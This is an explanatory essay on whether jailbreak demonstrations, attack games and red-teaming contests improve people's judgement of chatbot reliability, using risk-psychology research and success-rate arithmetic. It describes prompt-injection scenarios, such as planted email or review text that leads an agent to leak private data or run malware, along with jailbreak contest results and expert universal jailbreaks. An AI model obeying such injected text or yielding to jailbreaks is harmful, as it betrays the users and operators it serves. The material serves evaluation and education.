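# Do hands-on jailbreak demonstrations change how people judge AI reliability?

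## Jailbreak demonstrations and what it means to judge reliability well

A jailbreak demonstration is a talk, workshop, game or contest in which people watch an AI system break its rules, or try to make it do so themselves. Most use chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Several of the best-known games and contests began in 2023, and organisers have since run similar events for students, security professionals and members of the US Congress.

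Some organisers of jailbreak demonstrations mainly want data for researchers, and some want to find flaws before criminals do. Many also claim that seeing a chatbot fail, or making it fail, teaches people to judge better how far to rely on such systems. Testing that claim requires defining a few terms and then what "better" means.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and red teaming

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that gets an AI application to follow an outsider's instructions instead of those of the operator, who built the application on top of the model. Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

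Suppose a developer trains a model never to mention pineapple on pizza. A user who gets it to recommend a Hawaiian pizza has jailbroken it. Suppose a restaurant then builds an app on the same model to summarise customer reviews. A rival uses prompt injection if it posts a review whose text makes the app send every reader to the rival's restaurant. Someone the restaurant pays to attempt both attacks before the app launches is red teaming.

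People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", objected to its use for jailbreaking. Willison's definitions, reposted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, say that prompt injection occurs only when an application combines trusted instructions with untrusted text. NIST, the US standards agency, classified jailbreaking as prompt injection in a report on attacks against machine learning, and Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called that a misclassification.

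The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters here because they harm different people. Users jailbreak chatbots themselves, so people who never try it won't encounter a jailbreak in their own conversations, though they may be harmed by what someone else does with the output. Prompt injection can harm a user who did nothing unusual. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes attackers planting instructions in emails, websites or code that an AI agent reads during a task. The agent may then leak its user's private data or run malicious software.

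### What participants do

The presenter's demonstration is the least demanding format. In April 2026, researchers from NCITE, a counterterrorism centre funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, privately showed House members AI models without safeguards, according to a Politico report reprinted by the House Committee on Homeland Security (*House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI*, 2026). They returned on 1 September with seven laptop stations where lawmakers and staff could type questions themselves. Pedro Allende, a Homeland Security under secretary, called that experience "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson" compared with a briefing (NCITE, 2026). CivAI, a non-profit that gives live software demonstrations, similarly promises "a deep, intuitive sense of what AI can do".

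The models at the Capitol, however, already had their refusals disabled. NCITE calls such models "jailbroken", but a visitor who types a question into one is not jailbreaking it in the sense defined above, and learns nothing about how hard it is to jailbreak a model with its refusals intact.

In a guided exercise, participants attack a system under instruction and then discuss what happened. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes a workshop at TrustCon 2025 for trust and safety practitioners, academics, advocates and regulators. Participants role-played conversations with a "virtual therapist" and a history tutor. One participant falsely told the tutor that Sigmund Freud was afraid of spiders, and the model carried the error into later answers. A pupil could cause the same problem by accident. The workshop's stated aim was to teach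 people to plan a red-teaming exercise and turn its findings into recommendations.

*DAMAGeR* (Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini, 2025) describes a planned three-hour tutorial for 30 to 50 people: ninety minutes of background, an hour of attacks in timed rounds with discussion after each, and half an hour on what red teaming cannot address. That last half hour is unusual among these formats and seems the part most likely to stop people overgeneralising.

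In an attack game, a person scores by making an AI system break a rule, and no instructor is needed. The best known is Gandalf, which the security company Lakera launched in May 2023. Players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password, and each level has a stronger defence. Lakera's *Gandalf* (2024) reports that by July 2024 the game had drawn over a million players and more than 40 million prompts and guesses, and that almost 17% of players had reached the final level. Lakera says the levels teach AI security through practice. It also sells protection against the attacks the game demonstrates.

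In Tensor Trust, by contrast, players defend as well as attack. Each has a pretend bank account guarded by written instructions to an LLM. The defender loses money when a break-in succeeds and gains money when it fails. Watkins, Wang, Svegliato and colleagues present the game in *Tensor Trust* as a way to collect attacks for researchers to study, and make no particular promise to educate the players. The dataset eventually held over 563,000 attacks and 118,000 defences.

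HackAPrompt was a game with levels and a contest for money. AIcrowd's *HackAPrompt 2023 Challenge Rules* (2023) scheduled it for two weeks from 5 May, and Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0* offered $37,500 in prizes for beating "increasingly robust defenses". *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff et al., 2023) reports more than 600,000 prompts against three models. Schulhoff et al. also aimed to create a research dataset.

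Public contests have grown since. At the DEF CON 31 hacker convention in August 2023, 2,244 people each had 50 minutes to attempt up to 21 challenges, according to the organisers' release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Some tasks were quite mild, such as getting a model to do a sum wrong or vouch for an invented mountain range. The organisers wanted to better understand the technology's risks and limitations. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, a contest run by the security firm Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute drew 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 as successful.

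Teachers mostly use existing games. Digital Moment's *AI Prompt Injection game* has learners finish at least three of Gandalf's eight levels to introduce passwords, social engineering and hacking. Another lesson plan, *The Gandalf Challenge*, has pupils assess how easy LLMs are to hack and how effective their guardrails are. It also aims to let them experience the "illogical and inconsistent way generative AI sometimes behaves", which is relevant to everyday use as well as security.

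Organisers mostly publish counts of people, prompts and successful attacks. These counts show that the formats are popular and that attackers succeed, but they don't measure what players believed about AI reliability before and after taking part.

### Two failure rates

"How often does this chatbot fail?" could refer to two different rates. The ordinary failure rate is the share of normal, non-hostile uses in which the system gives a wrong or harmful result. The attacked failure rate is the chance that a person trying to break the system succeeds within a stated number of attempts.

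An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attackers broke every model, but success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 5% of the time, and 585 attempts, the contest's average per participant, would do so about 95% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn and some targets are easier to break than others, and these contestants spread their attempts over many models and scenarios. Still, a persistent attacker can be likely to break a system even when only one attempt in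 200 works.

Even these figures do not show how often attacks succeed in real use. Contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while real attackers often lack this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to this type of single-turn attack, not an estimate of real-world attack frequency. One success in a workshop also does not show how often an attack works. In Singapore's 2026 contest, which had over 80 participants from 14 countries, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) found that an app could protect its data once and reveal it another time in response to the same input.

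A contest in which every input is an attack cannot show how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use. A chatbot that withstands every attack might still answer a fifth of tax questions incorrectly.

Some decisions depend on a model's ordinary failure rate, and others also depend on its failure rate under attack. A student deciding whether to check a chatbot's dates needs the ordinary rate for history questions, and a doctor deciding how closely to reread an AI summary needs the ordinary rate for summaries. A company deciding whether an agent may open incoming email also needs the rate under attack, because strangers write the email. A legislator worried about terrorists needs the rate under attack by someone who keeps trying for weeks, and also needs to know whether that person could download a model that never refuses. The congressional demonstrations are relevant to that last question, but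 they don't establish either failure rate.

### Scoring a person's judgement

Calibration is the match between the failure rates a person expects and those that occur. If someone gives each of a hundred answers a 20% chance of being wrong, and about twenty are wrong, that person is well calibrated. Discrimination is the ability to tell which cases the system will fail on. Response bias is a tendency to trust or distrust the system regardless of the case.

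The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts, puts a number on this. For each answer, the person states a probability *f* that it is wrong. The outcome *o* is 1 if the answer proves wrong and 0 if it proves right. The score is the mean of the squared differences:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Saying "50%" every time earns 0.25.

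Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same ten chatbot answers, two of which are wrong. Ana gives three answers, including both wrong ones, a 60% chance each of being wrong, and gives the other seven a 5% chance each. Ben, who has just watched a live jailbreak demonstration, gives all ten a 60% chance each.

| Answers | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's squared error, each | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared error, each |
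|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 wrong | 1 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 1 right, but looks doubtful | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 7 right | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| **Brier score (mean of all ten)** | | | **0.07** | | **0.32** |

Ana gave the answers an average 21.5% chance of being wrong, close to the true error rate of 20%, and she gave the wrong answers a much higher chance than most of the right ones. Ben's average was 60%, and he could not tell which answers were more likely to be wrong. Someone who trusted every answer, giving each a 0% chance of being wrong, would have scored 0.20, which is better than Ben's score.

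Ana and Ben did equally well on the two wrong answers. The gap between them comes entirely from the seven good answers that Ben distrusted. A post-workshop quiz with only bad outputs would therefore have given them the same score, and anyone reading the scores might have concluded that the workshop had taught Ben something.

Ten answers are far too few to grade a real person. The score also may not show which skill a person lacks. Someone who said 20% for every answer would score 0.16, with perfect calibration on average but no discrimination. Finally, the score treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which they often are not. If the ten answers were drug doses, Ben's habit of doubting everything would be safer than blind trust, despite its worse score.

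### Trust and reliance

What people say about a system and what they do with it are measured separately. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, sort the definitions in 65 papers by whether they treat trust as a belief, an intention or an action. They call trust appropriate when a person believes a system is as trustworthy as it actually is. Believing it is more trustworthy than that is over-trust, and believing it is less so is under-trust. Reliance means acting on a system's output. One paper in the review measured reliance by counting how often participants used a model's prediction when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong.

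People can change their minds about a system's reliability without changing how they use it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system, an early kind of advice-giving software. The information brought users' confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The experiment is old and the software was nothing like a chatbot, but the result is a good reason not to assume that people who change their questionnaire answers also change their behaviour.

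Researchers still usually measure these judgements with questionnaires. *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a December 2024 survey of 123 US participants. Participants rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with statements such as that chatbots act in one's best interest. They also judged how likely chatbots were to produce various bad outputs. Such answers show whether a person tends to trust or distrust chatbots, but they cannot show whether that tendency is justified without observed failure rates for comparison. The paper also cites earlier findings that sceptical users often keep using chatbots.

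### Three possible results

A demonstration can improve calibration by moving the participant's expected failure rates closer to the real ones, for ordinary use, attacks or both. Ideally, it also improves discrimination, so that the participant checks a chatbot's citations more carefully and its spelling less.

Hands-on jailbreak demonstrations can make people overconfident. Someone who clears several levels of a jailbreak game may feel able to foresee failures in general, and someone whose attacks all fail may conclude that the system is safe. In both cases, the person's confidence has grown more than their accuracy, and asking them how much they learned would not reveal this.

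A demonstration can also produce indiscriminate distrust or fatalism. Indiscriminate distrust is Ben's problem, a response bias that makes people doubt good answers. Fatalism is the belief that failures cannot be prevented or guarded against, so precautions are pointless. The Brier score can fail to detect fatalism because a fatalist may estimate the failure rate correctly but keep using the chatbot and stop checking its answers.

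## How people weigh failures they read about and failures they meet

A person can learn that a chatbot invents court cases by reading a published error rate, or by using the chatbot until it invents one. Psychologists call a choice a decision from description when the person has read a summary of the odds, such as "fails 10% of the time", and a decision from experience when the person has only seen outcomes one at a time, without a summary. People given the same odds in these two ways make systematically different choices, which psychologists call the description-experience gap.

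*Experience and description* (Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga, 2018) treats description and experience as two ends of a continuum. It isn't obvious where a jailbreak demonstration belongs on it, because a player typing attacks is gaining experience, while someone in the audience is watching another person gain it. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff) leaves open how far watching counts as experience.

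Most of the evidence comes from gambles for small sums of money. Some of it applies quite directly to chatbots, but applying the rest takes guesswork.

### Choices that reverse

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a series of choices between two gambles. One choice was between an 80% chance of 4 points and a certain 3 points. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble. Each click showed an outcome drawn at that gamble's true odds. These students could click for free as often as they liked before choosing one button to play for real money, at two cents a point.

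Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the risky option, compared with 88% of those who clicked. The table shows this choice and three others from the same experiment.

| Risky option | Safe option | Rare event | Readers who took the risk | Clickers who took the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
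| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |

The last row most resembles a decision about AI. A person can accept a small certain loss, such as the time spent doing the work by hand, or use a tool that usually does no harm but occasionally does serious damage. Twice as many clickers as readers chose the gamble, although its average loss was slightly larger (3.2 points against 3). Across all six gambles, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and five of the six differences were statistically significant.

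The students who read the probabilities chose as prospect theory predicts. In this theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people multiply the value of each outcome by a "decision weight", and they give small stated probabilities too much weight. The students who learned by clicking chose as if they gave rare events too little weight. The researchers inferred these weights from the choices and did not ask the students how likely they thought each outcome was.

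The gap appears in all three versions of the button task that researchers have used. In the sampling version, described above, people explore for free and then make one choice that counts. In the partial-feedback version, every click wins or loses money, and people see only the result of the button they pressed. In the full-feedback version, they also see what the other button would have paid. With a chatbot, sampling would be trying it out on questions whose answers don't matter, and partial feedback would be using it for real work. Full feedback would mean also doing each job by hand to compare, which hardly anyone does.

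### The size of the gap

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled the raw data from studies of the sampling version, covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points when measured by how often people chose as if they underweighted the rare event, and 13.4 points when measured by how often their choices matched the predictions of prospect theory. Both are well below the 36 points found in the 2004 experiment.

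The gap varied widely by type of choice. It was about 20 points on both measures when one option was safe and the other risky, but 2.1 points on one measure and 7.5 on the other when both were risky. In their later paper, Hertwig and Wulff give slightly different figures for the same meta-analysis, 18.7 points for a risky against a safe option and 7 points for two risky ones. When one option was safe, the gap also grew as the rare event became rarer. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference.

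Choosing between a chatbot and a trusted reference book is something like choosing between a risky option and a safe one, while choosing between two chatbots is more like choosing between two risky options. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, how people learn about failures should affect whether they use a chatbot at all more than which one they pick, but experiments with gambles cannot establish this.

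### Failures that most people never see

The simplest cause of the gap is that people draw small samples. Students in the 2004 experiment clicked a median of 15 times for each pair of gambles, or about seven times per button. With so few draws, more people will see a rare event too seldom than too often. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble whose rare outcome has a 10% chance. On average, a person will see the rare outcome twice, but 392 people will see it once or never, 285 will see it exactly twice, and 323 will see it more often.

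Averaged over the six gambles, 78% of the students saw the rare event in their samples less often than its odds implied, and this affected what they chose. When the rare event was bad, 92% of those who had seen it too seldom picked the option that carried it, compared with 50% of those who had seen it at least as often as expected. In the pooled data of Wulff and colleagues, people missed at least one possible outcome entirely in 36% of trials.

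Serious failures of a chatbot may be far rarer than one in ten. Suppose that one answer in 200 is seriously wrong in ordinary use, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* uses is then

P(no failure) = (1 − 1/200)ⁿ = 0.995ⁿ

If a chatbot fails in 0.5% of uses and 1,000 people each use it 50 times, about 778 will see no failure, 196 will see one, and 26 will see two or more. People who judge by their own record will put the failure rate at zero if they saw no failure and at 2%, four times the true rate, if they saw one. The average of all 1,000 estimates will be correct, but no individual can arrive at the right figure this way, because 50 uses can only produce a record of 0%, 2%, 4% and so on.

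If a chatbot fails once in 200 uses on average, a person needs 139 uses to have an even chance of seeing a failure, and 598 to have a 95% chance. A run of uses without a failure is also weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. A chatbot that fails once in 17 uses on average has about a 5% chance of getting through 50 uses without a mistake.

Hertwig and Wulff make the same calculation for a doctor who gives the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. If the vaccine causes a seizure in 2 out of 10,000 children, the doctor would have to give 23,024 injections to have a 99% chance of seeing a seizure. Most doctors who say they have never seen a serious side effect are telling the truth, but their patients learn almost nothing about the risk from this.

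The formula simplifies by treating failures as independent. A chatbot's mistakes probably cluster by subject, so a person who asks only for recipes may never meet a fault that an accountant meets every week. Clustering would make users' personal records differ even more than the formula implies. The formula also counts every failure that happens, but users can learn only from the ones they notice. Nobody in the gambles could overlook a loss of 32 points, but a chatbot user can miss an invented court case because it looks just like a real one.

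### Whether small samples explain everything

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that the gap came almost entirely from sampling error rather than psychology. They obtained the raw data from the 2004 experiment and checked whether the clickers' choices agreed with prospect theory. Only 27% of choices agreed when they used the true odds, which the clickers never knew, but 69% agreed when they used the frequencies each student had actually seen. Among students who had read the odds, 63% of choices agreed.

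They also repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben Gurion University and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The median correlation between a student's estimates and the frequencies that student had seen was 0.97. On this account, people remember what they saw accurately and weigh it in the usual way, but they have seen too little. In a later paper, *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, Hadar and Fox (2009) found the gap less robust than researchers had assumed. They traced much of it to unequal knowledge of what could happen, since people who learn by clicking have to guess which outcomes are possible and which option is certain, while a written description tells them both.

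Sampling error probably explains most of the original result, but not all of the later ones. Wulff and colleagues picked out 3,681 choices in which the frequencies a person had seen came within a tenth of the true odds, and still found a gap. Other researchers designed studies to reduce or remove sampling error, for example by making people draw 100 times. The gap in those studies averaged 14.8 points and ranged from 3.5 to 26.1. Subtracting one average from another would not show how much of the gap small samples explain, because the studies used different gambles and some of the remedies changed the task in other ways. Wulff and colleagues conclude only that small samples are the largest cause, not the sole one.

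Recency, the tendency to give the latest outcomes more weight, looked like a second cause. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so people who rely on those will tend to neglect it. Later studies had conflicting results on whether the effect exists, and the meta-analysis suggests this may depend on who decides when to stop drawing. Later draws predicted choices better, by roughly four to eight percentage points, when people decided for themselves, but this advantage disappeared when the experimenter fixed the number of draws.

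People may stop drawing once they see an outcome that decides their choice, which would make the last draws look influential even if people remembered the earlier ones equally well. Wulff and colleagues point out that stopping this way cannot by itself cause people to underweight rare events. Recency therefore seems to explain little of the gap.

That leaves the possibility that people weigh odds they have learned by sampling differently from odds they have read. The evidence is inconsistent. Wulff and colleagues collected 32 analyses, which used widely varying methods. Of these, 12 found that people underweight rare events in experience, 14 found that they overweight them, and the rest were in between or inconclusive. Wulff and colleagues' own estimates suggest that people who sample give probabilities roughly proportional weight when one option is safe and overweight rare events when both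 are risky, but the researchers advise caution about these estimates too.

The two sets of findings need not contradict each other. *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2024) distinguishes between rare events that a person never drew and those that the person did draw. People can neglect a danger they have hardly met and still give too much weight to an unusual outcome that appeared in their sample. Two earlier analyses cited in the paper found that people overweight rare events in both description and experience, and more strongly in experience.

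For the chatbot that fails once in 200 uses, this would mean that the 778 users who saw no failure neglect the risk, while the 196 who saw one start from an inflated figure of 2% and may then act as if it were higher still. The 2% follows from arithmetic, but the idea that users would treat it as higher is a conjecture based on a disputed part of the research.

Until recently, researchers mostly compared people who read about both options with people who sampled both. Tiede and colleagues ran two experiments in which some participants read about one option and sampled the other. The usual differences between reading and sampling appeared when participants read about both options or sampled both. When participants read about one and sampled the other, the differences disappeared. They weighed the described and sampled odds alike and favoured neither option, probably because people who have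 to compare two options put them into common terms. Participants also tended to sample an option more when the alternative was described.

For AI, this suggests a simple remedy that somebody should test, which is to show people the measured error rate of one chatbot while they try out another. That might even out how they weigh the two, but it would not account for failures that the trial was too short to reveal.

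### Four states of knowledge

Hertwig and Wulff sort people facing a risk by whether they have a description of it, experience of it, both or neither. Their main example is again the MMR vaccine.

First-time parents know the measles vaccine's side effects only from descriptions. If a website dwells on the 2 to 16 children in 10,000 who have a fever-related seizure after the vaccine, they will probably give that small number too much weight. If a table also gives the risk of dying from measles without the vaccine, 9 to 28 in 10,000 people exposed to the virus, they have two small numbers to overweight, and the error no longer favours one side. People also judge a risk to be more likely when they read a warning that lists its parts, such as asthma attacks, lung cancer and heart disease, than when they read only that smoke is bad for health. Listing a chatbot's possible failures in a notice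 could plausibly have the same effect.

A doctor who ignores statistics and relies only on years of uneventful injections will tend to act as if a rare harm were rarer than it is. Most regular chatbot users are probably in this position. People who experience a very bad outcome early on are an exception. If they then avoid the thing altogether, they get no chance to correct their impression (the hot-stove effect). When they can't avoid it, their alarm usually fades. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study in which young drivers broke the speed limit less often for two months after a severe collision, then returned to their old habits.

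The research on gambles does not apply when nobody has experienced a risk or can describe it, as when the first reports of COVID-19 came out of Wuhan. People instead reason by analogy, asking whether the new virus is more like a cold or more like MERS. The first users of a new AI model can be in a similar position, and they will presumably judge it by the last model they used.

Many participants in a jailbreak workshop have read warnings about chatbots and have also used one for months without trouble. When people have both a description of a risk and their own experience, they often give more weight to the experience. Hertwig and Wulff point to the nearly 800,000 people who live in the danger zone around Vesuvius despite volcanologists' warnings and cash offers to move. The volcano last erupted in 1944, so most residents have never seen it erupt. They also cite an analysis of 14 well-known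 quirks in how people choose between described options. Most of these quirks disappeared or reversed after people had made a few choices with feedback, even though they could still see the full description.

How much a warning influences people depends on when they receive it and how complicated it and the task are. In experiments by Greg Barron, Stephen Leider and Jennifer Stack, a warning had more influence before people started choosing than the same warning did after a run of safe outcomes. An early warning can also set a lasting habit of caution. People rely less on a description when the task and its description become complicated. A warning about made-up citations should therefore do more good on a user's first day than after a hundred satisfactory answers, and a short warning should do more good than a long one. These are reasonable guesses based on experiments with gambles, and chatbot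 companies could easily test them.

Most people see a jailbreak demonstration only after they have used AI safely many times. Unlike a printed warning, a demonstration is vivid, and people who run it themselves experience the failure directly. It might therefore change their judgment when a written warning fails to. The gamble experiments do not settle this, because they compare a written warning with safe experience and never compare two kinds of experience.

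### From gambles to chatbots

The effect of small samples applies most safely to chatbots, because it depends on probability and not on how people think. Anyone who judges a chatbot by a few dozen uses will probably miss its rare failures. The claim that people misjudge even the frequencies they have seen is less certain to apply. Hertwig and Wulff list differences between description and experience in medical decisions, consumer choice, financial risk-taking and several other areas, so the distinction is not limited to gambling. They add that the differences do not always involve people giving rare events too much or too little weight.

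Good judgement about AI also requires both calibration, which is knowing how often a system fails, and discrimination, which is telling its good answers from its bad ones. Gamble experiments bear only on calibration, because one click on a button looks like any other and participants can't tell in advance which draw will lose. A chatbot's user often has some clue that an answer is wrong. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes self-driving cars, which people either trust or distrust as a whole, from tools that give advice, which people have to judge case by case, and the gamble experiments are more like the cars.

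Descriptions may help people tell an AI system's reliable answers from its unreliable ones more than the gamble research suggests. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports experiments in which some participants read short accounts of where an AI system tended to go wrong. These participants made more accurate decisions with the system's help than those who had the system alone. In a bird-identification task, they corrected mistakes that most people without the descriptions did not notice. But much of the improvement came from people relying on the system more in cases that no description covered, having learned where it was weak. An error rate alone could not have had that effect, because people can't tell from it which answers to doubt.

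*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) also provides a little evidence on people who already have experience with AI. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's suggestion and could then switch. Wrong suggestions misled 32.3% of those with previous AI experience and 40.2% of those without. When the suggestion was right and the participant was wrong, 47.1% of the experienced group switched, against 51.0% of the others. The experienced group was more sceptical of both good and bad advice, which is mostly a difference in response bias. It also judged advice slightly better, since its advantage on bad advice (7.9 points) was larger than its loss on good advice (3.9 points). Participants reported their own experience and the groups may have differed in other ways, so these figures don't show that experience caused the difference.

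Choices in the gamble experiments show what people think of the odds because nothing else is at stake. The choice to use AI also depends on things other than how reliable people think it is. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, largely because it was available and did not embarrass them. One student called AI "terrible at math". The study also quotes a student who would use it when stuck at two in the morning, because it was then the "only option".

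The most useful finding for jailbreak demonstrations may be that people report quite accurately the frequencies they have seen. Suppose a player breaks a chatbot on 8 of 20 attempts. If memory works as it did in Fox and Hadar's experiment, the player will remember a failure rate of about 40%. That figure will be accurate for the session, but it would be a mistake to take it for the failure rate in ordinary use.

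## Why an attack game shows an unrepresentative sample of failures

In the gamble experiments, a computer drew each outcome at random from the option's true odds. Many participants saw too few draws, but more draws would have brought their estimates closer to those odds. Playing an attack game for longer does not make its sample of failures representative, because players look for failures, usually choose when to stop, and attack whichever system the organiser provides.

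### How one system can alarm some players and reassure others

Suppose that each attempt to break a chatbot succeeds with probability *p*, and that no attempt affects another. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 2%, about 87% of players who make 100 attempts will break the chatbot at least once. Of those who stop after 20 attempts, about 67% will have seen every attempt fail. Players who break the chatbot have some reason to feel alarmed, and players who never do have some reason to feel reassured, although both attacked the same system. Only studies of players can show whether their trust changes this way.

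The table gives the chance of at least one successful attack on this chatbot, on one ten times harder to break, and on one ten times easier to break.

| Attempts | 0.2% of attempts succeed | 2% succeed | 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 89% |
| 20 | 4% | 33% | 99% |
| 50 | 10% | 64% | over 99% |
| 100 | 18% | 87% | over 99% |
| 200 | 33% | 98% | over 99% |

Many players stop at their first success, because the game moves them to the next level or because they have reached their goal, and this distorts their personal success rates. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, someone who succeeds on the fifth try and stops has a personal rate of 20%, ten times the true figure. If every player continued until their first success, their personal rates would average about 8%. Lucky players raise that average, and the median player, who needs 35 attempts, would have a rate of about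 3%. An organiser who pooled everyone's attempts would still get 2%, so a contest can publish an accurate rate even when many players' own rates are too high.

### Where the formula breaks down

Players learn from each refusal, so their tenth attempt is usually better than their first, and their chance of success rises faster than the formula predicts. They also share solutions, and developers fix the weaknesses players find. The US government restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026 over a cybersecurity jailbreak, and AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the model returned worldwide on 1 July with that jailbreak addressed. Attacks made in June therefore faced different defenses from attacks made in July.

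The formula also uses the same *p* for every task. Suppose a contest has 100 tasks and 2% of attempts succeed on average. If each task has a 2% chance, 100 attempts at each will break about 87 tasks. If ten tasks have a 20% chance and the other 90 cannot be broken at all, the average is still 2%, but 100 attempts at each will break only ten. For a given average, more variation between tasks always means fewer broken tasks.

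In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters. They put each of 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, 50 times and got at least one compliant answer to 83% of them. An earlier study that tried the same requests once each reported compliant answers to 31%. If every request had the same 31% chance of success on each try, 50 tries should have succeeded on practically all of them, so some requests must have been much harder than others. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different settings and graders.

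*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect in general terms. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt so far has failed shrinks by a constant factor with each further attempt. Averaged over many problems, that chance shrinks far more slowly, by roughly a constant factor each time the number of attempts doubles, because a few problems have tiny success rates. The single-problem formula is therefore a decent guide to one player attacking one task but describes a whole contest poorly.

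### Levels that have a solution

Designers make the levels of an attack game beatable because players would soon leave a game that nobody could win. In September 2025, the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of active players solved the first challenge, and that half had their first success within about 19 minutes of opening a challenge.

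The 98% is less impressive than it looks because the paper counts people as active only if they solved at least one challenge, which excludes anyone who tried and solved none. Of all 504 people who registered, 42% solved the first challenge, though many of the rest may never have tried. More importantly, a designer made sure that each level had an intended solution. A player who finds it learns something about that level, but hardly anything about how often a randomly chosen chatbot would fail under attack.

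Organisers also choose targets to suit their own purposes. At DEF CON in 2024, players attacked OLMo, an open model whose guardrails were less advanced than GPT-4's, according to a prizewinner's account published by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. An open model suits researchers who want to study its flaws in detail, but a player who judges the chatbot on their phone by a win against OLMo is judging a different product from the one they attacked. The extreme case is the demonstration to members of Congress, which used models whose refusals had already been disabled.

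### Who plays, and what they are told to look for

What a player sees depends as much on the player's skill as on the chatbot. If 0.2% of a beginner's attempts work, the beginner has an 18% chance of breaking a chatbot at least once in 100 attempts, while an expert whose attempts work 20% of the time has an 89% chance of breaking the same chatbot in ten.

The way attacks are chosen can greatly affect how many of them work. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tests how well models resist universal jailbreaks, which it defines as reusable attacks that succeed on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemistry or hacking. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 attacks that a computer assembled at random from a stock of known components with 500 that experts assembled from the same stock. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks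 (about 6%) and 385 of the expert attacks (77%) were universal jailbreaks. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Neither method found any universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The experts and the random search mostly succeeded against the same weak points. Ranking the ten pairings of a subject with one of the two weaker models by success rate gave almost the same order for both methods (a correlation of 0.93). So extensive unskilled testing can reveal which system is weaker, and on which subjects, while badly underestimating how easily an expert would break it. One beginner with 20 attempts would probably not learn where the weaknesses are or how easily an expert could exploit them.

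The HackerOne contest had a similar split among its human players. Of the 124 who solved ten or more challenges, 73 also beat the final one. Another 46 players, who had solved fewer than ten, tried the final challenge, and one beat it.

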